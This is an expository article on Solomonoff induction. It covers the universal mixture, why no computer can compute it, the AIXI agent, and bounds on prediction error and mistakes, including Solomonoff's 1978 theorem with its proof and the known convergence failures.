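# Solomonoff induction: how much error the ideal predictor makes and how much data it needs

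## Sequences, programs and the ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It describes an idealised predictor that considers every explanation of its data that a computer program could express, and forecasts the next observation by averaging the predictions of all these programs, with more weight on shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, and researchers use it mainly as a standard for how well a predictor could do with unlimited computing power but limited observations. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that the theory has lately regained some visibility because deep learning researchers keep turning to it to help explain why their systems work.

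The problem goes back to the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought that every mathematical problem could be stated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff raised the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning, which did not seem to fit this form. McCarthy suggested that if a machine printed the beginning and then kept printing, its further output might count as a reasonable extrapolation. The discussion went no further. Solomonoff's later theory in effect applies McCarthy's suggestion to all machines at once.

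### The task

The predictor receives a sequence one symbol at a time, with only 0s and 1s in the simplest case. Before each symbol appears, it gives a probability for 0 and a probability for 1. It then sees the symbol and adds it to the record. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that one can rephrase classification, regression and most other learning problems as sequence prediction.

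The environment, written μ, is the true probability distribution that generates the sequence, and the predictor does not have access to it. For any finite string x, μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x, and μ(1 | x) is the probability that a 1 comes next after x. Rathmanner and Hutter give the examples of a fair coin and an ordered deck of cards. The coin lands on each face with probability one half, whatever came before. The deck is a deterministic environment, meaning that it produces one particular sequence with probability 1, so the next card is certain given the cards already turned over.

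The informed predictor knows μ and uses it to forecast. It never errs on the deck. On the coin, it always gives each face a probability of one half. If it has to name a face, it is wrong half the time, but no method could do better on average. Raw error is therefore a poor measure of a predictor, and we should instead compare its error with that of the informed predictor in the same environment.

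The theory assumes throughout that some program can calculate μ(x) to any desired accuracy. This admits every environment that a computer with a supply of coin tosses could simulate, which is a very large class. Sterkenburg still considers the assumption hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as anyone knows, is not subject to the computational limits of statisticians.

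### Measuring an explanation by its length

Comparing explanations by length requires a fixed language to write them in. A universal machine provides this language. It is a computer that can run every program, including programs that imitate any other computer. Choosing a different universal machine changes all lengths by at most a constant.

Programs here are self-delimiting strings of bits, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where a program ends without a special end marker. If each bit of input is set by a fair coin toss, the tosses spell out a given program of n bits with probability 2^(−n). Because no program begins another, no sequence of tosses can spell out two of them. The values 2^(−n) therefore sum to at most 1 over all programs and can serve as prior probabilities.

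The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints it. If a million-bit string consists of 01 repeated 500,000 times, a program with a loop and a counter can print it, and a few hundred bits may be enough. A string produced by a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2^999,980 programs are shorter than 999,980 bits, while there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

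The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes μ. It can differ greatly from the complexity of the sequences μ produces. For a fair coin, K(μ) is tiny because the program only has to halve the probability at every symbol, but nearly every long string the coin generates is incompressible. For a deterministic environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, up to a small constant.

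### The Solomonoff mixture

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff proposed four models of prediction. One assigned each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. The paper contained few rigorous results, and Solomonoff was not certain that the first model was equivalent to the other three. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, gave the framework a rigorous basis in 1970 and 1971.

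The modern definition has two forms. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) starts from random programs. Connect a universal machine to a source of random bits, and let it read them as its program and write its output symbol by symbol, never erasing. The Solomonoff mixture M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

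Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and "minimal" means that no shorter opening part of p produces x. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth to the sum, and a 20-bit program contributes about a millionth.

The other form is a weighted sum over distributions:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x), summed over all computable explanations ν.

The two definitions are closely related because the random bits fed to the machine can begin with a program for some distribution ν, which happens with probability about 2^(−K(ν)). The bits after it then serve as the coin tosses that ν needs to generate its symbols. Sterkenburg presents the exact statement as a representation theorem: the functions one can obtain from random programs on some universal machine are exactly those one can obtain as a weighted sum with some computable set of weights. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) give a sum within a constant factor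 of the random-program M.

The sum has to include programs that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more, because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that keep printing. As a result, the probabilities M gives to 0 and to 1 add up to slightly less than 1 at each step, which makes M a semimeasure. Solomonoff rescaled the two predictions so that they add up to 1.

The predicted probability that a 1 follows the string x is M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x). *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes this as giving more probability to continuations that keep the complexity of the whole string small. It is also ordinary Bayesian updating, which a toy case with three hypotheses illustrates. The hypotheses "all ones", "alternating, 1 first" and "fair coin" start with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as if their programs were 1, 2 and 2 bits long. The symbols 1, 0, 1,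 0 then arrive. After each symbol, Bayes' rule multiplies every weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

| Seen so far | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Mixture's probability of 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
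| 1010 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.971 |

The second symbol rules out "all ones", despite its larger prior weight. The fair coin is never ruled out, since it can produce any string, but its weight relative to the alternating hypothesis halves at every step. The product of the probabilities that the mixture gave to the four observed symbols is 0.266. This is slightly more than the 0.25 that the alternating hypothesis contributes alone, and it can't be less, because a sum of non-negative terms is never smaller than any one of them. For M, this property is called dominance, and the theorem that bounds M's total expected error by a constant times K(μ) depends on it.

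The mixture's forecasts can be badly off when the truth is one of the hypotheses it has come to doubt. Relative entropy measures the gap: it is the average, taken under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one. Suppose the fair coin generated the symbols after all. Once 10 has appeared, the mixture gives a 1 probability 0.9 where the truth gives 0.5, and the relative entropy is

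0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits.

It is zero when prediction and truth agree, and positive otherwise.

### Why no computer can run it

A computer can approximate M(x) from below. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls and converges to M(x). But it is never safe to stop, because a short program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may still print x later and add a large amount.

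Predictions are somewhat harder to approximate. M(1 | x) is a ratio of two rising totals, so its estimate can move up or down as the computation continues. It is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but without showing how close the current estimate is.

No algorithm can compute M's predictions. The proof is a diagonal argument, which Sterkenburg traces to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose some program computed M's predictions. Then another program could run it and, at each step, print a symbol to which M gave probability one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, so its program is one of the explanations in the mixture, and dominance keeps M's probability for the sequence above some fixed positive number however long it grows. But M gives the first t symbols a probability of at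 most 2^(−t), which eventually falls below any fixed positive number, so no such program can exist. The same construction gives, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence on which its forecasts never converge.

A halting oracle, an imagined device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops, would remove the obstacle. A program can keep a running total for M(x) and stop as soon as the total exceeds one half. The oracle's answer for this program shows whether M(x) is larger than one half. Ten such questions, each halving the remaining interval, fix M(x) to within a thousandth. In this theory, "unlimited computing power" means something like a halting oracle, and a very fast computer would not be enough.

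Leike and Hutter treat limit-computability as the minimum that any ideal must meet, arguing that an ideal no ordinary machine could approximate would be useless. Sterkenburg gives it less weight, because anyone who has to issue a forecast must decide when to stop the approximation. If a computable rule makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which fails by Putnam's argument. If no computable rule makes it, the method can't be carried out. This is a sound objection to M as a practical method, but M can still serve as a benchmark, because we can say how much the ideal predictor would learn from given data without running it.

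### The ideal agent

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the mixture from prediction to action. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI gives every computable environment ν, meaning a way the world might respond to its actions, a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)). It updates the weights as above and picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average, in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments under this weighting, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

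Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to classify uncomputable problems by the oracles that would solve them. A halting oracle can solve every limit-computable problem. Problems at the next level require an oracle that decides whether programs with access to a halting oracle halt. Leike and Hutter place the two ideals in this hierarchy as follows.

| Object | Level | What would compute it |
|---|---|---|
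| M(x) | approachable from below | a halting oracle |
| M's next-symbol probabilities | limit-computable | a halting oracle |
| The same, with programs that fall silent removed | above limit-computable for some universal machines | a second-level oracle |
| AIXI, nearly optimal version | limit-computable | a halting oracle |
| AIXI, exact | at most one level above limit-computable | a second-level oracle |

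Exact AIXI is harder to compute than M because two actions can have equal value. With a halting oracle, an agent can calculate the value of each action to as many digits as it likes. Finitely many digits are enough to reveal a difference, but no number of digits can prove that two values are equal, so an agent that must take the exactly best action can wait forever. An agent that accepts any action within some small margin ε of the best value can instead calculate each value to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, adds that the margin may shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

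Leike and Hutter state that exact AIXI is not limit-computable, but the proof of hardness above that level concerns an agent optimal for a specially built environment. For AIXI itself, their summary lists only a lower bound at the level of the halting problem. The result for the nearly optimal agent also depends on how one adds up rewards. Leike and Hutter's version counts every reward received. Hutter's original formula counted only rewards in histories that never end, and under it even the nearly optimal agent can fail to be limit-computable. Later work established sharper properties of AIXI's value calculations, but according to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these do not directly improve on the limit-computable approximation.

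Oracles would thus supply every value of M and every choice AIXI makes, but not the next symbol. For any program that prints the sequence observed so far, infinitely many others print the same symbols and then differ from it later, and only further symbols can distinguish them. How much data does a predictor still need if computation is unlimited?

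## The bound on total prediction error and its proof

Solomonoff answered this question in 1978. He proved that the gap between M's forecasts and those of the informed predictor, added up over an endless sequence, is finite. The length of the shortest program for the environment sets the limit. Writing h_t for the symbols seen before step t, the theorem is

Σ_t E[ Σ_a ( M(a | h_t) − μ(a | h_t) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

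The inner sum adds up the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones for each symbol a that could come next. E is the average over all sequences that μ might generate. The outer sum runs over all time steps, so the left side is the total expected error. On the right, K(μ) is measured in bits, and the factor ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to the units of the natural logarithm. The bound does not depend on the running time of the program for μ, so a source that needs a trillion years to compute each symbol has the same bound as a fast source with a program of the same length.

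### The proof

The argument begins with dominance: M is never smaller than any one term of its weighted sum. The term for the true environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so for every finite string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

This is exact when M is the weighted sum. When M is defined by random programs, Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states it with an extra constant in the exponent, which adds a constant to the final bound.

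Next, rearrange the inequality and take logarithms:

ln( μ(x) / M(x) ) ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The right side does not depend on x, so the true source's advantage over M is bounded by the same constant for strings of any length. Since the inequality holds for every string, it also holds on average over strings drawn from μ.

The third step uses the chain rule of probability, which says that the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the log ratio for n symbols is the sum of n log ratios, one per symbol. The log ratio at step t, averaged under the true probabilities, is the relative entropy between μ's forecast and M's forecast at that step. The expected relative entropies of the first n steps therefore add up to at most K(μ) ln 2. Since none of them is negative and this bound holds for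 every n, the infinite sum is also at most K(μ) ln 2.

It remains to show that the squared error at a step is at most the relative entropy at that step. With two symbols, let y be the true probability of a 1 and z the predicted one. The claim is

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

Both sides are zero when z = y. With y fixed, the right side minus the left side changes with z at the rate (z − y) × (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). Since z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore can't shrink as z moves away from y in either direction, and since it starts at zero, it is never negative. In the earlier example, where the mixture gave a 1 probability 0.9 and the true probability was 0.5, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.51 (the 0.74 bits from before, in natural units). The probabilities of 0 differ by as much as the probabilities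 of 1, so 2(y − z)² is the squared error summed over both symbols. Adding up the inequality over all steps gives the theorem.

In the toy mixture of "all ones", "alternating" and "fair coin", the coin has weight 1/4, which takes the place of 2^(−K(μ)), so the bound is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the coin generates the symbols, the expected squared error is 0.28 at the first symbol, 0.02 at the second, 0.18 at the third and 0.10 at the fourth, and it roughly halves at each step after that. It rises at the third symbol because half of all sequences begin with 11 or 10 and so still match one of the two false hypotheses. The total is about 0.70, half the bound. The relative entropies add up to exactly ln 4 in the limit, so in this example the whole gap between the total error and the bound comes from the last step of the proof.

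### The factor of one half, and larger alphabets

Many texts give the bound as ½ K(μ) ln 2. Solomonoff restates the 1978 theorem in this form in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2003). This version covers binary sequences and counts only the error in the probability of a 1. The error in the probability of a 0 is the same size, so counting both doubles the bound to K(μ) ln 2.

In 2001 Hutter proved the theorem directly for any finite alphabet, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. Writing each symbol as a block of bits and applying the binary theorem would change the problem, because the predictor would see a symbol's first bits before forecasting the rest. Hutter's proof sorts the possible next symbols into two groups: those to which μ gives more probability than the predictor does, and all the others. Merging each group into a single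 symbol never increases the relative entropy. The squared errors of the separate symbols add up to at most twice the squared difference between μ's and the predictor's total probabilities for a group, and the binary inequality then completes the proof.

The larger alphabet also lets us account for the probability that M loses when programs stop producing output. We can treat "nothing more appears" as an additional symbol that μ never produces. This symbol adds a square to the left side of the inequality and nothing to the right, so the theorem holds for M without rescaling, a result that Solomonoff credits to Péter Gács. Rescaling still lowers the bound, because it raises the probabilities that M assigns to strings.

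Hutter's proof works for any finite or countable list of hypotheses with positive weights, as long as the list contains the truth, and it does not use programs. The bound on total prediction error is ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. Hutter's 2001 paper also bounds the number of wrong guesses and outlines an extension to other kinds of loss.

For N hypotheses of equal weight, w is 1/N and the total expected error is at most ln N. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 models of whether it will rain each day, and one of them is correct. The limit is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, or about 3.5 if we count only the error in the probability of rain. An ordinary computer can run this mixture if it can run the models.

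Doubling the length of the list adds ln 2 to the limit, as does one more bit of program length. An environment with K(μ) = 1,000 therefore has the same limit as one hypothesis in a list of 2^1,000 equally weighted ones. No physical computer could go through such a list, but the amount of data needed to learn which entry is right grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. This is why a predictor with unlimited computation can learn so much from so few observations.

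### How often the forecasts can be far off

For K(μ) = 1,000 bits, the total expected error is at most 1,000 × 0.693 = 693. In the binary case, counting only the probability of a 1, it is at most 347. Each step at which M's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.1² = 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 347/0.01, or about 34,700. For errors of more than 0.01, the limit is about 3.5 million steps.

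These are expected numbers, so the number for a particular sequence can be higher. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter notes that the probability of exceeding the expected limit by a factor of 1/δ is below δ. In the example, the chance that M is off by more than 0.1 on over 3.5 million steps is therefore below 1 percent. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) proved a much tighter limit in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. They measured the gap between two forecasts by the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, and showed that the sum of these gaps exceeds K(μ) ln 2 + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). With c = 10, the chance that M is off by more than 0.1 on more than about 70,300 steps is below 1 percent.

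The average error falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. Over the first million symbols from a 1,000-bit source, the mean squared error in the probability of a 1 is at most 0.00035, or a typical error of about 0.02. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* uses relative entropy to make the general point that M extrapolates well once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it.

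The theorem limits the total error but not when large errors occur. A finite sum allows isolated large errors arbitrarily late, so Solomonoff's inference that the error at step n must fall faster than 1/n is right if the error declines steadily, but not in general. In Solomonoff's own example, a system answers questions about algebra until its errors are very small, and is then asked about linguistics. Its errors will rise. This is consistent with the theorem, because a source that can answer questions on both subjects has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the limit is larger from the start. But a user who has seen only algebra can't know this. K(μ) is normally unknown, so the bound describes how much M must learn in a given environment, but can't be used to show from the record so far that the learning is over.

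### Convergence, and the sequences where it fails

A finite total implies that M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. If errors above some fixed size had a positive chance of recurring forever, their expected number would be infinite, which the bound rules out. Hutter explains that one predictor can approach every computable μ, even though different sources call for different forecasts, because the sources also produce different sequences. Sequences typical of one source are untypical of another, so the data lead M to the right forecasts.

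The difference between M's probability and the true probability converges to zero even for symbols that never appear, but their ratio is guaranteed to approach 1 only for symbols that do appear. Hutter and Muchnik give an example in which a 1 has probability 1/(2n³) at step n, so the sequence is all 0s with probability 0.45. After a long run of 0s, M still gives a 1 a probability of at least about 1/n², because a program that prints a given number of 0s and then a 1 can be short. Both probabilities go to zero, so their difference does too, but M overstates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

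"With probability 1" also allows the theorem to fail on a set of sequences that μ produces with probability zero, and for decades it was unclear which sequences these were. A natural guess was that they all look abnormal in some way. The standard notion of a normal-looking sequence is due to Per Martin-Löf. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every statistical test that an algorithm could carry out, such as a check that it has the right long-run frequencies. Equivalently, there is some constant c such that M never gives any opening segment of the sequence more than c times the probability that μ gives it.

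Researchers expected M to converge on all such sequences, and a standard textbook contained a proof, but Hutter and Muchnik found that the proof was wrong. Dominance and randomness together keep the ratio of M(x) to μ(x) between two positive constants, but the ratio can still move up and down between them. Whenever it changes, M's forecast differs from the true probability.

Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample, first published in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, uses a fair coin as the source. They build a sequence one symbol at a time, choosing 0 if M gives the resulting string of n symbols a probability of at most 2^(−n) and 1 otherwise. M then never gives the first n symbols a higher probability than the coin does, so the sequence is random by the second definition. They also construct an explanation ν that a computer can approximate from below. Wherever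 the sequence continues with 01, ν predicts the 0 with certainty and gives the string so far at least half the probability M does. If M's forecasts settle at one half on this sequence, adding enough of ν to M gives another universal mixture whose forecasts don't, so at least one of the two mixtures fails to converge to the coin's probabilities.

That left open whether a better choice of weights could avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, proved that it can't, because every universal mixture fails to converge on some sequence that is random for the fair coin. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended Hutter and Muchnik's result and one of Lattimore and Hutter's to any computable source whose next-symbol probabilities all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

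Saarinen regards these failures as further evidence against the idea that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for learning. They do refute the claim that M learns the truth on every sequence that looks typical. But they seem to matter little in practice, because the bound on total expected error still holds and a real coin produces one of the bad sequences with probability zero. The known examples are also constructed using M's own values. Lattimore and Hutter cite a result by Miyabe that every universal M converges on sequences that pass even the tests that require a halting oracle. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a different predictor that converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, but it does not dominate all computable explanations, and according to Lattimore and Hutter nobody knows how fast it converges.

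### Sources that no program computes

All of this assumes that μ is computable. Hutter relaxes the assumption in two ways. In the first, the true source is one of several computable sources, chosen at random at the start, and the probabilities of the choice may be uncomputable. M still dominates the resulting distribution, with a constant at least as large as the smallest of the candidates' weights in M.

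In the second case, the true source μ is uncomputable but close to a computable source ν. The log ratio of μ to M is the log ratio of μ to ν plus the log ratio of ν to M. If the total relative entropy between μ and ν over all time is at most c, then the total expected error of M is at most K(ν) ln 2 + c.

The condition is demanding because small discrepancies accumulate. Take a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number close to one half, and let ν be a coin with a computable bias that differs from it by 0.001. The relative entropy is only about 0.000002 per toss, but it reaches 2 after a million tosses and 20 after ten million, so no finite c is large enough. M can do better than any single ν by shifting to more accurate values of the bias as data come in. Hutter shows that for sources with an unknown continuous parameter, the total relative entropy grows only with the logarithm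 of the number of symbols. For one coin, the total is roughly ½ ln n plus a constant, and the first term is about 7 after a million tosses and 10 after a billion. The total may no longer be finite, but the average error per toss still goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes that Solomonoff induction may converge even for some uncomputable sources.

A different version of the bound needs no true source at all. Log loss charges a predictor, at each step, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared. A forecast of one half costs 1 bit, and a forecast of one quarter costs 2. Let ρ be any computable predictor and x any string, whatever produced it. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality for ρ gives

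log loss of M on x ≤ log loss of ρ on x + K(ρ) bits.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the bound in this form, which holds for every sequence without averaging. On the string 1010, for example, the toy mixture has a log loss of 1.91 bits. The alternating hypothesis has a log loss of zero and a weight of 1/4, so the mixture's loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most 2 bits.

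Any systematic forecasting method that people could follow can presumably be run as a program. If so, this bound suggests that M predicts at least about as well as every such method on every sequence, whether or not the world itself is computable.

The inequality still holds when the data come from an uncomputable source, but it may guarantee little. For example, a device could emit the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. These digits are Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. M's total log loss on the first n digits therefore stays within a constant of n bits, so overall it does no better than a predictor that always gives 50% odds. A predictor with a halting oracle could name each digit with certainty. M matches computable predictors here only because they do no better than chance overall either. The term K(ρ)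 can also be large. If a skilled forecaster's method takes a billion bits to write down, M's total log loss may exceed that forecaster's by up to a billion bits.

The guarantee also depends on how one measures loss. The online discussion *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, begun by Ebtekar (2022), was about whether M's decisions, as well as its probabilities, keep up with every computable rival on every sequence. Tor Lattimore replied that no deterministic rule can achieve this when the task is to name the next bit. For any such rule, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is wrong at most half the time on that sequence. This is compatible with the log-loss bound, because "always 0", read as a forecast with certainty, has infinite log loss after its first mistake. Hutter's reply pointed to methods that guess partly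 at random, which do obtain good bounds on arbitrary sequences.

Many sequences are only partly unpredictable, and M learns to predict some of their bits. Suppose an arbitrary source repeats every bit, as in 00 11 00 00 11. A program can predict the second bit of each pair by copying the first, wherever the first comes from. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that M's error on bits fixed by a computable pattern goes to zero, whatever the other bits are. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) start from this theorem in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that the theorem holds only for the rescaled version of M.

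Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some computable patterns the error on the predictable bits goes to zero so slowly that its sum is infinite. The squared errors have a finite sum, but their bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, while the bound in Solomonoff's theorem is proportional to that length. For a pattern that takes 100 bits to describe, a bound on the order of 2^100 is too large to be useful in practice. They obtain a polynomial bound when a program must compute the predictable bits from the preceding symbols within a fixed computable time limit.

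## A sequence without noise: how many mistakes, and when

The binary digits of π form a deterministic environment. A short program prints them forever, and the informed predictor never errs. To compare M with it, we take the bit with the higher probability under M as M's prediction. Hutter shows by an elementary argument that M then makes at most K(μ) mistakes over the whole infinite sequence.

### Why each wrong guess is expensive

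When M predicts the wrong bit, it has given that bit at least as much probability as the right one. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the right bit had probability at most 1/2. Each wrong prediction therefore at least halves M's probability for the whole record, and a right prediction never raises it, so after m wrong predictions this probability is at most 2^(−m). Because μ gives every digit of π probability 1, dominance keeps M's probability for the record at or above 2^(−K(μ)). Therefore m ≤ K(μ).

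M's probability for the record is the combined weight of all the programs whose output still matches it. When M guesses the next bit wrong, at least half of this weight belongs to programs that print the wrong bit or nothing more, and the actual bit eliminates them. With 1,000 equally weighted candidate sequences, M can make at most nine wrong guesses, because a tenth would leave less weight than the true sequence has by itself.

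If the shortest program for the binary digits of π takes 500 bits, M makes at most 500 wrong guesses, and probably far fewer. M's total log loss on the digits is at most 500 bits, and each wrong guess adds at least one bit. A right guess at even odds also adds one bit, so M could make 500 wrong guesses only if it were certain every time it was right. It can't be certain early on, because a program for a fair coin might take only 20 bits. That program gives any particular 480 digits a probability of 2^(−480), so after 480 digits it contributes 2^(−500) to M, as much as the program for π. Ten digits later, the program for π outweighs it by about a thousand to one. M's forecasts should therefore stay fairly close to even for the first few hundred digits and become nearly certain soon afterwards.

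A predictor can also guess at random, choosing each bit with the probability M gives it. If the right bit has probability p, the chance of an error is 1 − p, which is at most ln(1/p). Summing over all steps shows that the expected number of errors is at most K(μ) ln 2, or 347 for the 500-bit program. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the bound in this form.

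Solomonoff's 1978 theorem does not imply this result, because it limits only the sum of the squared errors. Hutter pointed out that error probabilities of 1/n would be consistent with the theorem, because their squares have a finite sum even though the probabilities add up to infinity. The theorem does give a weaker limit on the number of mistakes made by the rule that names the more probable bit. Each wrong guess means that M's probability was off by at least one half, so its square adds at least 1/4 to a total of at most ½ K(μ) ln 2. The rule can therefore make at most 1.39 × K(μ) mistakes, or 693 for the 500-bit program.

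The halving argument also works for larger alphabets, since the right symbol still has a probability of at most one half whenever M predicts another. A symbol from a larger alphabet can carry several bits of information, but Chernov and colleagues note that the limit on mistakes can't be lowered in general, since a sequence may use only two of the symbols.

### No predictor does better on every sequence

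Hutter gives a matching lower bound. It uses 2^n binary sequences, one for each possible string of n opening bits, and applies to any predictor whose guesses depend only on what it has seen. If each bit is chosen to be the one the predictor does not guess, the first n bits form a string that begins one of these sequences. The predictor therefore makes n errors in a row on that sequence. If the 2^n sequences have equal weights, the upper bound is also log₂(2^n) = n.

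The same construction shows that K(μ) is close to the best possible limit for M. Let each sequence continue with zeros after its first n bits. A program can store those bits and the value of n in at most n + K(n) bits plus a constant. For n = 1,000, K(n) is at most about 17 bits plus a constant, so every predictor makes 1,000 mistakes on some sequence whose complexity is only slightly more than 1,000 bits. This also holds for a predictor with a halting oracle, because none of the first n bits can be worked out from the bits before it. Guessing at random can at most halve the worst-case number of mistakes. Averaged over all 2^n sequences, any method gets half of the first n bits wrong, so its expected number of errors is at least n/2 on at least one sequence.

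Different weights would lower the limit for some sequences and raise it for others. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that weights a short program can calculate never lower it by much. If a program of c bits can calculate the weights w, then K(μ) is at most log₂(1/w(μ)) + c, up to a constant, so M's limit is at most about c mistakes above the limit that w gives, whichever sequence is the true one.

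### A switch after l zeros

The limit applies to the number of mistakes, and M may make one of them very late in the sequence. Suppose a sequence is l zeros followed by ones forever. A program for it needs only the number l and a few fixed instructions, so its complexity is K(l) plus a constant. This is small even when l is huge. For l around a million, K(l) is at most about 29 bits plus a constant, and for l = 10^100 it may be no larger, because a program can calculate 10^100 from a short formula.

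After l zeros, M gives a 1 a probability of 2^(−K(l)), up to a constant factor, where K(l) is the length of the shortest description of l. The probability is at least that large because a program that prints l zeros and then a 1 contributes this much. To see that it is no larger, note that no sequence can begin with more than one of the strings 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, so a standard theorem turns them into a code that describes l in about log₂(1/M(l zeros, then 1)) bits. K(l) can't exceed that length by more than a constant, so M's probability for l zeros and then a 1 is at most a constant times 2^(−K(l)). M's probability for the l zeros alone stays above a fixed positive number, because a short program prints zeros forever. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the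 probability of a 1 after l zeros, which is therefore also at most a constant times 2^(−K(l)).

When l is large, M therefore predicts 0 at step l + 1, where the ones begin, and is wrong. This mistake adds about K(l) bits of log loss, which is nearly all that the bound allows, so the loss on all other steps totals at most a constant number of bits. M thus makes few mistakes on the sequence, but at least one comes after l observations that gave no sign of the change.

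M gives a switch more probability at some steps than at others. For most l, 2^(−K(l)) is at most 1/l, but it can be much larger for a number with a short description. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* illustrates this with sunrises: M gives more probability to a failure on day 2^20 than on a typical nearby day. This looks odd, as the paper acknowledges, but people also expected major software failures on 1 January 2000. Similarly, a device with a 32-bit counter may behave the same way for 2^32 steps and then change when the counter overflows. M can't give a switch high probability too often, because its probabilities for a 1 have a finite sum on an endless run of zeros. The effect also fades if one doesn't know when the sequence started, because one then has to average over many possible values of l.

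No other predictor could avoid late mistakes. If a predictor always predicts 0 once it has seen N zeros in a row, it makes a mistake on every sequence of this kind that switches after step N. If there is no such N, it wrongly predicts 1 infinitely many times on the sequence of all zeros, one of the simplest sequences there is.

### When the last mistake comes

Only finitely many programs have k bits or fewer, so only finitely many deterministic environments have K(μ) ≤ k. Since M makes finitely many mistakes on each, there is some step T(k) after which it never errs on any of them. The halting problem prevents us from calculating T(k), or even an upper limit for it, so we can't use it to tell when learning is over for every environment of a given complexity.

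Of all programs of at most k bits that eventually halt, the longest-running one takes l steps. A slightly longer program can run it, count its steps, and then print l zeros followed by ones. The extra instructions have some fixed length c, so this sequence has a complexity of at most k + c. For large k, K(l) is large because only finitely many numbers have short descriptions. After l zeros, M then gives a 1 a probability below one half and errs at step l + 1. So T(k + c) is greater than l.

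Suppose that some computable function f bounded T. To decide whether a program of k bits halts, we could run it for f(k + c) steps. If it were still running, it would have run longer than the slowest program of its size that halts, so it would never halt. We could then solve the halting problem for every large k, which no algorithm can do. So no computable function of K(μ) bounds the time of the last mistake.

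A program of a few hundred bits can count to 10^(10^100) before it halts, so the last mistake on a sequence of similar complexity can come after more steps than that. The predictor still makes at most a few hundred mistakes on this sequence. A halting oracle could find l, but only the symbol at step l + 1 shows whether the switch happens.

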